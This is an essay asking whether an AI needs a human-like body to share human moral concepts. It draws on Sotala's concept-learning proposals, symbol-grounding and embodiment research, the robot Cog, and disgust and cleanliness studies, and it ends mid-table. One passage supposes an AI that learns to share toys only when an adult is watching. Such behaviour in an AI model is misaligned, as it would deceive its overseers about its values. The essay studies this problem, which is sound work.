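# Does an AI need a body to share human moral concepts?

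## The proposal to give an AI a human-like body

Embodiment is the view that a creature's body helps determine how it thinks. One proposal for making artificial intelligence (AI) safer applies this view. If people understand harm, care and fairness partly because their bodies can hurt, go hungry and need looking after, then an AI might come to understand these things in a similar way by learning about them through a robotic or simulated body. Proponents hope that such an AI would be easier to instruct and less likely to carry out an instruction in a way that nobody wanted.

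Kaj Sotala sketched a version of this proposal in April 2015, in the discussion of his post *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015) on the online forum LessWrong. He was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He imagined giving the AI a "childhood" in which programmers would gradually raise its power and intelligence while they interacted with it in a training environment and told it what they considered good or bad. As the AI tried to collect as much positive feedback as it could, it would form concepts that approximated human morality. He added that it might even have a humanoid body at first, to give its concepts a more human-like grounding.

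Here, a concept is a mental or computational grouping that lets a learner treat different situations as the same kind of thing. For example, a toddler who calls both a terrier and a wolfhound "dog" has the concept of a dog.

Sotala saw two obstacles. A long childhood requires a slow takeoff, in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it slowly enough to leave time for an upbringing. He also expected the AI's values to depend heavily on those of its programmers, which not everyone would accept. Jacob Cannell, a commenter who was then working on software for running neural networks, thought this was largely unavoidable unless somebody gave the first advanced AI away for free, and even then he doubted that most people would take the time to educate it. He still considered a gradual upbringing the most realistic route to general AI. He thought that once an AI reached about the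 level of a child, it could teach itself, mainly by reading the internet, and human supervision would have to speed up to match.

Cannell agreed with Sotala about the body, but for different reasons. He thought a humanoid body made sense if the AI was to do human kinds of labour, act in virtual productions or deal with people in general, which is also the usual commercial argument for humanoid robots today. These reasons are about usefulness and have no bearing on whether the AI would understand harm as people do. Cannell also said that a virtual humanoid body has many advantages, with a physical robot as a special case, and he later built his own safety proposal around simulated worlds.

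Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, also described a scenario in which the AI has no body, drawing on word-embedding models. These models turn each word into a long list of numbers, so that words with related uses get related lists. The numerical step from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen", although nobody set out to teach the models about gender. An AI might learn moral concepts the same way if it had to predict the "right" answers in a vast set of human moral judgements. Someone would have to find a large, suitable data set, and it would be noisy because people disagree. Sotala thought the noise might even help, since the AI would then be sure only of values that nearly everyone shares.

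Cannell asked what would happen after the AI learned to read an English description of a moral situation and predict how good or bad people would find it. An AI that acts in the world has to evaluate its own history of observations rather than sentences, so something must connect the two skills. Sotala agreed and said he hadn't really thought about how to ground such values further. Today's chatbots are closer to this second scenario than to the childhood, since their makers train them on enormous quantities of human text and then on human ratings of their answers.

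### Why nobody can simply write the definitions down

The background to the exchange was Sotala's paper "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI", which appeared at the 2015 *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). MIRI explained when announcing the paper that a sophisticated AI may need to base its behaviour on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights. Nobody can give these concepts an explicit formal definition, but an AI must still acquire them to behave well.

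That sounds close to a contradiction, and readers told Sotala so when he posted a draft of the abstract in *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. One reader compared the distinction to two ways of teaching somebody about the moon: describing it very precisely, or pointing at it and saying "that thing". Sotala confirmed that he meant roughly this. Defining well-being would mean listing the necessary and sufficient conditions for something to count as an instance of it, while specifying it could mean building a system that can learn the concept on its own.

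Even a concept with an official definition can stop working when the world changes. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of landownership in American law, which traditionally gave an owner control of everything above the land, to an unlimited height. After aeroplanes were invented, this rule could have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, and ownership from then on extended only a limited distance above the land. Congress and the Court could revise the rule because they could weigh what landowners would lose against what travellers would gain. A machine that had learned the old rule without the reasons behind it would have had no basis for that judgement.

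A poor definition is more dangerous in a more powerful machine. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its formal specification might not match its programmers' intentions. His example is a system told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. That instruction is of little use unless the system also knows what it means to harm a patient.

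Teaching an AI a moral concept by feedback avoids the need to define it, but the AI may learn a different concept. In *Concept Safety*, Sotala quoted a worry that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised in 2012. People seem quite good at inferring the correct general rule from particular corrections, and the three suspected that this is partly because people share a genetic design. Sharing, for instance, comes partly from an inborn disposition to return favours. An AI without that disposition could receive the same praise and scoldings as a child and still form a different concept, such as handing over a toy whenever an adult is watching.

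In his workshop paper, Sotala reviewed evidence suggesting that the human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. His main claim was that, if so, engineers might build an AI that forms concepts by similar criteria and could therefore arrive at similar concepts. He also argued that rewards play a large part in shaping concepts. The major challenges he named included the embodied nature of human thought, the vestiges that evolution has left in it, the social nature of concepts, and the need to compare an AI's representations with human ones. His draft abstract had called the first three "complications", but he changed the word after a reader observed that the paper treated them as core problems.

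A humanoid body responds to the challenge of embodiment, and perhaps in part to the social challenge, but not to the evolutionary one. For example, Armstrong and his colleagues traced the human concept of sharing partly to genes. A body shaped like ours would not give an AI the dispositions that come from our genes, so somebody would have to design those separately.

### Grounding, and what counts as a body

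A symbol or internal representation is grounded when perception, action, feeling or use connects it to what it is about. For example, the word "hot" is grounded for anyone who has touched a hot stove.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more characters. Harnad called this difficult, but people who decipher ancient languages and secret codes manage something close to it because they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world. Someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, without that support, could never get from the characters to their meanings, he thought, and this was more like the task that a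 purely symbolic model of the mind faces.

Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Virtual Embodiment* that Harnad's objection also applies to word embeddings, because these models represent a word by the other words that appear near it. Sotala's scenario of an AI without a body is therefore open to the same objection, at least where the AI receives moral judgements only as text.

Harnad's own remedy is fairly modest. A learner first needs internal copies of what reaches its senses, which he called iconic representations, so that it can compare two sights and judge how alike they are. To name what it sees, it also needs detectors for the features that distinguish members of a category from things it could confuse them with. Harnad called these categorical representations and expected most of them to come from experience. A learner that can identify horses and stripes in this way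 can learn other categories from descriptions. Once told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could in principle recognise a zebra at first sight, and the word "zebra" would be grounded through the words "horse" and "stripes".

So only an elementary set of words needs direct contact with the world. A camera might be enough for "horse" and "stripes", which refer to visible things, but it is less clear what a moral word like "harm" requires. If the concept of harm can be built from things an observer sees, such as damage, crying and the loss of abilities, then it is like the concept of a zebra, and pictures with a good description may be enough. If felt pain has to be part of the concept, no number of pictures of injured people will provide it.

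The answer also determines what sort of body would help. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that AI research has no consensus on how to understand embodiment, and proposed dividing it into external and internal embodiment. External embodiment means having sensors and actuators (such as motors and grippers) that let an agent perceive and change its environment. A dinner guest uses this kind of embodiment to see the salt shaker, reach for it and pass it along. Kadambi and colleagues use their own dinner example to argue that understanding language draws on bodily experience as a whole. On their account, the question "Where is the salt?" calls up the listener's awareness of their location and bodily state, how a hand grips a salt shaker, the plan of passing it, and the speaker's indirect request. Awareness of one's bodily state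 is part of internal embodiment.

Internal embodiment means having body states, such as energy or damage, that the agent senses and must regulate. When a person runs low on energy, for example, they feel hungry and have to eat. Kadambi and colleagues argue that these signals differ fundamentally from sight and hearing because survival depends on keeping the underlying quantities within narrow ranges. They also observed that most AI research had focused on external embodiment, and that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to large language models that take in images as well as text.

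Virtual embodiment means controlling a simulated body in a simulated environment, as a video game player does. Kiela and colleagues wrote that one could teach a system what bumping into a wall means by having a robot bump into walls repeatedly, or by having a virtual agent bump into virtual ones. They favored the virtual agent largely because it would learn faster. They guessed that a physical robot would take much longer than a human lifetime to develop extensive language, because the learning methods of 2016 needed millions of samples to solve tasks that people find trivial.

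They also spelled out the kind of advantages that Cannell had only mentioned. Designers can make a virtual world more complex as the agents in it improve, which suits a long research programme, and they can revise quickly. They can test ethically delicate behaviour without immediate damage in the physical world. Agents can also learn from one another without a human involved at every step. This last advantage is hard to reconcile with the childhood Sotala described, in which moral instruction consists of human feedback. A simulation can speed up what an agent learns from bumping into walls much more easily than it can speed up the programmers' feedback.

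A virtual body is a kind of external embodiment, and it has internal states only if someone programs them in. Much the same is true of a robot. Sotala did not say whether his humanoid would have internal states such as hunger, and the word "humanoid" describes only a shape. A machine with two arms, two legs and a face may have little to regulate internally beyond its battery charge and motor temperature.

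### The four claims

As a plan for making AI safer, the proposal needs four things to be true:

1. Bodily experience shapes human moral concepts.
2. Text and pictures fail to convey what the body contributes.
3. An artificial body would supply it.
4. An AI with human-like concepts would act by them.

Each of these claims can hold to a degree. Sotala wanted the body to add to what the AI learned from feedback, so a modest version of the plan is still defensible if a body helps somewhat and doesn't take too much time or equipment. The stronger version, that no AI could share our moral concepts without a body, is right only if claims 1 and 2 hold almost without exception.

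Claim 1 could be true and the body still be unnecessary. People constantly write about pain, hunger and disgust, and they film and photograph each other. If that record contains enough traces of what the body contributes, a model can recover the contribution from it, and claim 2 fails. Andy Clark, a philosopher who has written at length on the embodied mind, took a position that points this way in *You Are What You Eat* (2015). He doubted the common prediction that the best learning machines would be alien intelligences, because they learn from data we produce. Kadambi and colleagues disagree. In their view, a model that interprets "heat" has never felt warmth, and its understanding remains statistical. But they expect more training and better architectures to remove many of the failures that such models still show on perception tasks. This leaves open what the models would then lack apart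 from the feeling itself. The dispute over claim 2 depends largely on whether anyone can name a difference that would appear in an AI's judgements or conduct.

Claim 3 is partly about engineering and partly about which features of the human body to reproduce. Existing robots and simulators provide some of what is needed if hands and eyes matter most. If hunger and pain matter most, a robot needs states that it must protect, and it is debatable whether a falling number in its memory can play the same role as hunger in a person.

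Claim 4 is of a different kind. Concept alignment is the degree to which an AI and humans group and relate things in the same way, and value alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues or respects what humans value. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project on human-like concept learning for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended $20,000 in funding. The reasoning was that AI systems must understand human values in order to respect them, and that this requires concepts similar to ours. Even if that is right, it shows only that concept alignment is necessary for value alignment. It may not be sufficient, since a torturer can understand pain very well and still inflict it.

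In a reply to a commenter on *Concept Safety*, Sotala acknowledged that an AI could work out what its makers wanted and have no motivation to do it, because they had failed to teach it to care. He hoped to state the AI's goals in terms of a human-like understanding of the world, and to have it care about the same things as people do before anyone let it out of confinement. He described the work on concepts as "hacking at the edges" of that problem.

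## How a body could shape what a learner treats as alike

A body shapes a learner's concepts only if it changes which situations the learner treats as alike. Researchers have suggested several ways this could happen. A body determines which events are pleasant or painful, and a learner may group situations by the pleasure or pain they lead to. A body also supplies perceptions and movements, which people may partly repeat when they think. People may also use metaphors drawn from bodily experience to understand abstract matters such as guilt and honesty.

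### Grouping situations by reward

Sotala's account draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (an animal or a computer program) tries actions and learns which of them bring rewards. As a very rough approximation, he divides the brain into a reward function and a learner. The reward function detects conditions such as hunger or the arrival of food and sends a positive or negative signal. The learner learns how to get as much reward as it can. Evolution could provide an animal with some basic signals but not with a response to every situation, so the animal had to learn the rest.

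The reward of a situation is what the agent gets in it. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A hungry person at the door of a restaurant hasn't eaten yet, so the reward is zero, but the value is high because a meal is only a few steps away.

Sotala argued that agents form concepts by grouping situations with similar prospects. Suppose an action in one situation brings a reward, and four other situations each lead to that situation in a single step. The agent should develop a common concept for those four and treat them as more similar to the rewarding situation than to situations many steps away. A restaurant door, a full fridge and a friend's kitchen at dinner time look different, but a hungry person can treat them as the same kind of thing.

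Sotala illustrated this with a program that the AI company DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015. The program learned to play 49 Atari video games and performed at human level or above on 29 of them. In one, Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. DeepMind's researchers mapped the program's internal representations of moments in this game and coloured each moment by its value. Moments with similar values lay close together, including some that looked different on screen, while some that looked alike but had different values lay further apart. He described the result as a primitive concept space.

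The map is weaker evidence than it may seem. DeepMind had trained the program to estimate value, so it is unsurprising that its representations reflected value. It is also doubtful that the program had a concept of a ship or an alien. A person who knows the game would adapt quickly if the ship moved to the top of the screen and fired downwards, but nothing in the map suggests that the program could.

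Sotala extended his account from food and pain to morality by adding that rewards can change what a person finds rewarding. If parents praise a child for sharing toys, the child eventually wants to share even without praise. In his view, human values are concepts that group situations in which we once obtained rewards, and these concepts have since become rewarding in themselves.

He also gave a reason why bodily rewards might keep a concept stable as the learner gets smarter. A physicist who studies quantum mechanics may conclude that "location" is not a fundamental feature of the world, but still won't step out of a sixth-floor window and still gets hungry. Some human rewards stay tied to immediate sensations, which do not change when a theory does. An AI that knew harm only through descriptions might have nothing comparable to keep its concept stable when its understanding of the world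 changed.

### A worked example: the pan, the knife and the rain

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that damage to the learner's body counts as a reward of −10 and everything else counts as 0. The learner multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step until it arrives.

When a learner with a human-like body is one step from touching a hot pan, the value of its situation is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The value is also −9 when its hand is about to close on the blade of a knife. Both situations end in damage, so the learner has a reason to put them under one concept, "hurts", even though a pan and a knife don't look much alike. When its hand is two steps from the pan, the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × (−10) = −8.1, so that situation belongs near the other two. Rain does this learner no damage and has a value of 0.

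Now take a robot whose shell resists heat and blades but lets in water, which ruins its electronics. The same calculation gives different results:

| What happens at the next step | Value for the human-like body | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The hand touches a hot pan | −9 | 0 |
| The hand closes on a knife blade | −9 | 0 |
| Rain falls on the body | 0 | −9 |

The robot's concept of "hurts" covers rain, and presumably puddles and spilled drinks, but not the pan or the knife. If its owner told it to keep a toddler from getting hurt and it relied on this concept alone, it would bring the child in from the rain but wouldn't keep the child away from a hot stove.

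The example supports the idea that different bodies can lead to different concepts, but it also shows that the body's own role can be small. All the differences in the table come from the reward function. A programmer could give the same robot −10 whenever its hand touched something hot or sharp, although neither would damage it, and the pan and the knife would then both have a value of −9. The same would work for a simulated hand. Even a chatbot could learn to treat the two as alike if human raters marked it down for suggesting either as a toy.

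One advantage of a real, vulnerable body over a list of penalties is that steam, acid and falling bricks would damage it even if no programmer had thought of them. Sensors could detect that damage and supply a signal, even for mistakes that raters don't see and so can't correct.

The example also covers only damage to the learner itself, whereas harm as a moral concept mostly concerns damage to others. People can often guess what will hurt someone else by asking what would hurt themselves. The robot in the table would guess wrong about the pan, the knife and the rain. Sharing people's vulnerabilities would therefore help a learner predict what hurts them, but it wouldn't make the learner care whether they get hurt. Sotala's account allows such care to develop. He suggested that someone who strongly opposes gay rights may change their mind when their own child comes out, because the concept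 now affects a person they love.

Much concept learning has little to do with reward. Sotala himself wrote that the human brain seems to have an automatic component that builds models of the environment without reward. For example, children discover that the volume of a glass is separate from its height, though few of their values depend on the difference. Connections between neurons also tend to strengthen when the neurons are active together, whether or not the person gains anything. The robot in the example could watch people in a kitchen, notice that pans and knives both make them cry out, and form a concept of things that injure humans. It would have this concept alongside its own "hurts", without being penalized for touching either object.

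### Re-running perception and action

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) that thinking about something partly reactivates the brain states that occur when people perceive it. His account connects concepts to the body through perception and memory. He opposed the view that the brain translates perceptions into a separate internal code. The symbols of such a code would resemble words, and the words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", even though the colour blue is more like green than red. If the brain instead reuses perceptual states, things that people perceive as alike will tend to be alike in thought.

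In Barsalou's example, someone looking at a car attends to its wheels, doors and windows, and the brain records the neural activity behind each of these perceptions. As the person walks around the car and climbs in, the brain adds records of other experiences, such as the sound of the engine, the movement of pressing the pedal and mild excitement about the power. These join the records from other cars to form what Barsalou called a simulator, which can produce a simulation of a car when none is present. He held that a concept is a simulator, and that an unfamiliar object counts as a car if the car simulator can produce a satisfactory simulation of it.

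These simulations are sketchy and often unconscious, so the theory does not require people to see pictures in their heads. They can also include the position of one's limbs and feelings such as hunger or happiness. Barsalou thought that genetic predispositions almost certainly play a central role in building simulators. If so, a body alone may not be enough to give a learner human concepts.

He inferred that two intelligent systems that perceive differently may also have different concepts, which he called variable embodiment. Even people with normal colour vision distinguish colours slightly differently, so each shopper looking for bananas has a slightly different yellow in mind. Their concepts still largely agree because most people perceive colour through roughly the same mechanisms. A robot with a camera would share some of these mechanisms, but if it had never been in a state like pain,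 it would have nothing to re-run when thinking about pain.

Moral concepts are harder to connect to perception than the concept of a banana is. Barsalou proposed that people represent an abstract concept by simulating a sequence of events, including their own inner states, and focusing on one part of it. For anger, something blocks a person's goal, and the person then has intense feelings and often responds with something like disapproval or revenge. This account could be extended to cruelty, though Barsalou did not do so in that work. The events would include someone injuring a helpless person, and the inner states would include a memory of pain and perhaps the urge to intervene. On this account, a learner that had only watched such events would have only part of the concept.

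In a commentary published with Barsalou's article, the philosopher Fred Adams and the psychologist Kenneth Campbell questioned whether these reactivated states are part of the concept. Thinking of a pencil may activate brain areas for moving the hand, but people who lose the use of their hands can learn to write with their feet, so hand movements cannot be part of what makes something a pencil and may only be associated with it. Adams and Campbell also pointed out that people understand a thousand-sided figure through its definition, without distinctly perceiving one. The same doubt applies to moral concepts. If thinking about an injury makes people wince, the wince may be part of their concept of harm or only an effect of it. If it is only an effect, an AI that never winced could still have the whole concept.

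*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes a similar argument at a Santa Fe Institute workshop on embodied intelligence in April 2022. Participants asked the psychologist Daniel Casasanto whether the evidence linking motor areas to word meaning was all correlational. He answered that experiments that impaired motor regions, for example by magnetic stimulation, had also impaired the understanding of relevant words. Such experiments are better evidence than correlations, but they do not directly concern words like "unfair".

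At the same workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa discussed drugs that temporarily paralyse patients by blocking signals from nerves to muscles. The patients stay conscious and can think more or less normally. A participant added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking, though they had developed their mental abilities through earlier interaction with the world. If a body matters mainly while a learner is acquiring its concepts, an AI could keep those concepts after its makers took its body away. This would fit Sotala's suggestion of giving an AI a humanoid body "at first".

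### Moral ideas built on bodily ones

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson hypothesised that all human thought and language rests on physical patterns from our sensory and motor systems, as the roboticists Brooks and Stein (1993) summarised it in *Building Brains for Bodies*. On this view, everyday metaphors reflect these patterns. For example, people "confront" facts as if facts could block their way.

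Lakoff and Johnson included moral ideas among those people understand through bodily metaphors, and English offers many examples. Honest people are "upright" and have "clean hands", while cheats play "dirty tricks". These metaphors can influence what people infer. Dirt spreads by contact and washes off, so people may expect guilt to rub off on a wrongdoer's friends and an apology to clear it away. Standing up takes effort and balance, so a person who resists temptation "stands firm" and one who gives in "falls". Such metaphors could also affect what people treat as alike. Bribery and sexual misconduct have little in common as events, but someone who thinks of both as dirty may put them in the same moral category.

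Barsalou accepted that metaphor helps people elaborate abstract concepts but denied that it could be enough on its own. Lakoff and Johnson had suggested that people understand anger as hot liquid exploding from a container. Barsalou objected that someone who knew only this would hardly understand anger and couldn't tell which features of the liquid apply to it. The same objection applies to purity. A person must already know a good deal about guilt to see that it can spread like dirt but doesn't come off with soap. Barsalou added that a familiar metaphor may just be a second meaning of a word. In "John exploded in anger", "exploded" may bring to mind a sudden outburst without any thought of liquid, and "upright" may just mean honest to most people who use it.

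People easily extend words beyond their physical sense. The philosopher Guy Dove, whose talk Millhouse and colleagues also summarise, gave the examples of an international "body" of scientists and a "family" of technologies. He argued that learning a language, with its arbitrary links between sounds and meanings, helps people to think this flexibly. If he is right, even humans get part of their abstract concepts from language.

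### Cog and the case for a human form

The argument so far supports giving an AI some kind of body, but not specifically one that looks human. In 1993, Brooks and Stein at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed building a humanoid robot with active vision, hearing, speech and dexterous hands, partly to develop a flexible machine and partly to understand human cognition. Drawing on Lakoff and Johnson's ideas, they intended to use physical interaction as the basis for more abstract abilities.

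In Brooks and Stein's plan, the robot would first learn distinctions such as up and down or near and far by sensing and moving. It would start to respond in the same way to whole classes of input, and an observer could then describe its behaviour in symbolic terms, for example by saying that it had put the red blocks together. They called these early generalisations proto-symbols. Next, the robot would produce the same internal activity without the outside stimulus, which resembles the re-running that Barsalou later described. Language would eventually let it use symbols to explain its own workings to itself. Because the robot would operate at human speed, people could guide its arms by hand and tell it when it had done well, much like the programmers in Sotala's imagined childhood.

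MIT News reported that Brooks's group gave its robot, Cog, a human shape because they believed that human thinking depends on having a human body, in robots as well as in people. "Our experience of the world is very constrained by our bodies," Brooks explained. The researchers also thought that people would find a human-looking robot easier to interact with, and they considered such interactions critical for Cog. In an earlier article, MIT News (1994) quoted Brooks as saying that he did not want his robots to be "aliens". He said he would know the project had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off, though that would have shown more about the students' feelings than about Cog's concepts.

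Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998), who built the robot Cog, named four essentials of human-like intelligence: development, social interaction, embodiment and integration. Even if Cog had learned human concepts, that would not have shown how much its body contributed, because it was built to combine all four.

### Which features of the body do the work

In the discussion of Sotala's *Concept Safety*, Jacob Cannell claimed that for any given data, criteria of success and constraints, there is only one best way to organise the data, apart from different encodings of the same solution. Learners rarely find it, but he thought that good ones should end up close to it and therefore close to each other. A body affects all three conditions, because its senses provide data, its vulnerability and needs set criteria of success, and its shape constrains what the learner can do.

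A body's shape determines which situations a learner can get into. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) observe in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that the same AI would have different abilities and constraints in a child-sized robot than in one the size of a truck. A machine without arms will never be about to touch a hot pan. The robot Cog was fairly well equipped, with a head, neck, shoulders, arms and more than 20 actuated joints, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. But it had no legs. A robot that cannot walk or stumble has little bodily basis for understanding "standing firm", so by Lakoff and Johnson's theory, Cog lacked much of what it would need to form the idea of moral uprightness.

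The same description lists microphones and sensors that Cog could use to distinguish sounds, colours and movement. These would be useful for blocks and faces. But human ideas of purity probably owe more to smell, taste and nausea, and to the fact that dirty food makes people ill. A metal humanoid cannot catch an infection. Dirt may at worst jam one of its joints, which is a poor starting point for the idea of a guilty conscience.

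Vulnerability matters most for the concept of harm, as in the examples of the pan and the knife, and it depends little on the body's shape. A humanoid with a steel hand has no more reason to avoid a hot pan than a steel box does. Need may matter in a similar way for fairness and care. People argue about fair shares of food because they all have to eat, and they learn about care as infants who would die without it. Cog had some basic drives, but only because its makers programmed them in.

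Brooks recognized that a body's chemistry matters as well as its shape. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil quotes him as objecting that Kurzweil's ideas neglected the "bath of neurotransmitters and hormones" in which the brain works. The same objection applies to a humanoid made of motors and cameras. Kurzweil replied that these chemicals carry relatively little information and are easier to model than neurons. He also suggested virtual bodies in virtual environments. If he is right, engineers can use software to give a machine of any shape artificial counterparts of hunger and pain.

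One advantage of a human shape, regardless of what the robot feels, is that it would make the robot easier to teach, including about right and wrong. People point, nod and follow each other's gaze when they talk about what is in front of them, and a robot with a head and hands can take part. A good teacher may still achieve much of the same with a screen and a camera.

### Whether other minds have to learn as people do

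Brooks and his colleagues modelled their robot on humans because humans are the only systems that everyone accepts as intelligent. But we cannot tell from a single example which features intelligence requires. Birds flap their wings to fly, but aeroplanes don't need to. Similarly, a machine might form the concept of harm without being physically injured.

This objection refutes the claim that intelligence always requires a body, but the proposal here is only about sharing human concepts. Copying the way humans learn those concepts is a reasonable bet when nobody knows which parts of the process matter. Still, sharing a concept requires grouping things the same way, and different learners can learn to do so in different ways. Cannell's example is that the first stage of visual processing in the cortex breaks an image down into edges at particular orientations, and artificial networks trained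 on natural images learn similar filters, although they have no eyes and no evolutionary history.

Sotala was more cautious, noting that the argument assumes that what is optimal for living cells is also optimal for digital computers, and that the human brain is close to the optimum. He thought the second assumption might hold for combining sight and touch but doubted it for evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics. He also pointed to evidence that people have specialised abilities for understanding one another, whereas Cannell attributed this understanding mainly to general learning.

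Moral concepts may be a harder case than edges, because it is unclear what they are optimal for. If they reflect the particular needs of human bodies, an AI with other needs could study the same world and organise it differently. But the needs don't have to match exactly. People who have been blind, deaf or unable to walk since birth discuss harm and fairness with everyone else, so people can evidently share moral concepts despite large differences in body shape and senses. But almost all of these people get hungry and feel pain.

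## What human evidence says about the body and morality

If bodily experience shapes human moral concepts, it could do so in three ways. A bodily state could briefly sway someone's judgement, as when a person with a bad taste in their mouth judges a thief more harshly. Bodily experience could help children acquire moral concepts, which they might then keep even if they lost the experience. Or people might be unable to have certain moral concepts without it. An AI would need a body only in the last case. If the body only sways judgement briefly, designers would probably prefer to leave that influence out, just as we wouldn't want hunger to affect a judge's sentences.

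Most experiments have tested the body's momentary influence on moral judgment, because psychologists can easily give volunteers a bitter drink but can't raise children to never feel pain. Evidence about acquiring and having moral concepts comes mainly from people who lost, or never had, some part of ordinary bodily or emotional experience.

### Clean hands and lenient judgements

People speak of a clean conscience, and under Lakoff and Johnson's theory this metaphor might affect how they think about guilt. In *With a Clean Conscience*, Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) tested whether cleanliness makes people more lenient. In their first experiment, they used words to make some participants think of cleanliness. In the second, participants watched a disgusting film clip and some then washed their hands. In both experiments, the cleanliness group judged certain actions less wrong than the other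 participants did.

Psychologists often express such a result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a d of 0.6 is a difference of 9 points. In the first experiment, cleanliness lowered the ratings by a d of 0.60. But with only 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.23 to an increase of 0.04, so the true effect could have been very large or absent.

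Schnall acknowledged another weakness in the hand-washing experiment, according to National Geographic's *Clean thoughts can soften moral judgments*. The experimenter had told volunteers that the room needed to be clean and tidy, and this remark may have influenced them more than the washing did.

In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both experiments using the original materials, with 208 participants in the first and 126 in the second. These samples gave them a more than 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, but they found no evidence that cleanliness made people more lenient. In the first experiment, the two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.01 standard deviations.

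Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that many of the new participants had chosen the most severe ratings. If nearly everyone puts an act at the top of the scale, the ratings can't show much difference between groups. In her original data, cleanliness had also made less difference for the stories that received more extreme ratings.

Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, examined whether cleanliness affects moral judgements only when people are not conscious of it. In an online experiment with 214 participants, cleanliness led to more lenient judgements among those who put little effort into the task. *With a Clean Conscience*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, also lists an inconclusive replication attempt from 2018. Perhaps cleanliness slightly influences the judgements of some inattentive people, but an effect this fragile could hardly explain why people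 have a concept of wrongdoing.

### Disgust and harsher judgements

Disgust seems a better candidate, and it has an advantage for experiments. People usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, so anger already contains a moral judgement. But rotten meat is disgusting even if nobody is to blame for it. If disgust at rotten meat made people condemn a shoplifter more harshly, the feeling itself would have to be the cause.

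Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, review experiments that tested whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In the earliest, researchers hypnotised participants to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". The participants then judged the same misdeeds more severely if the description contained that word. In experiments that Schnall and colleagues published in 2008, participants made harsher judgements after smelling "fart spray". Sitting at a filthy desk, remembering something disgusting or watching the filthy toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting* had a similar effect, but only on people who are very attentive to their bodily states. In a pilot study, participants' judgements did not change when they put their arms into a disgusting, gooey substance.

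Landy and Goodwin then combined all the experiments they could find, including unpublished ones, in which the source of disgust had nothing to do with the act that participants judged. They found 51 studies with 5,102 participants in total, and 50 of those studies tested whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. The average effect was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgements.

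Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high. The published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones only 0.03, which suggests that researchers and journals tended to publish positive results. After a statistical correction for missing studies, the estimate was −0.01. Landy and Goodwin also pointed out that many experiments may have provoked disapproval as well as nausea. Someone working at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and a viewer of the toilet scene may disapprove of the drug addict in it. They therefore regarded 0.11 as a plausible upper limit.

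A stronger hypothesis is that disgust can make people condemn acts that aren't moral matters. Across 13 studies, Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21 on judgements of such acts. They called the evidence preliminary because the seven unpublished studies showed no significant effect and the same doubts about disapproval apply.

#### The bitter drink

There was still some reason to expect larger effects from taste. According to one theory, disgust began as a response that made people spit out bitter and possibly poisonous food, and people later came to feel it towards immoral acts too. Tastes and smells also had larger effects than pictures in Landy and Goodwin's analysis, partly because it included an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) that had the third-largest effect in the collection.

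Eskine's group gave 57 participants a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water and asked them to judge six misdeeds. They excluded three people who had guessed the study's purpose. The 15 people left in the bitter group judged the misdeeds much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or the sweet drink (d = 1.22). The effect was strongest among political conservatives, though there were only 19 of them.

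*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 attempts to repeat this experiment at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. The labs used the original six stories, including ones about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog, a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes, and a person who removes library books without checking them out. Participants drank one serving of their drink before the first three stories and another before the rest. People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water.

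It made almost no difference to their moral judgements, which they gave on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Drink | Average rating of wrongness | Effect of the bitter drink by comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.7 | – |
| Water | 68.9 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Sweet | 71.3 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.09) |

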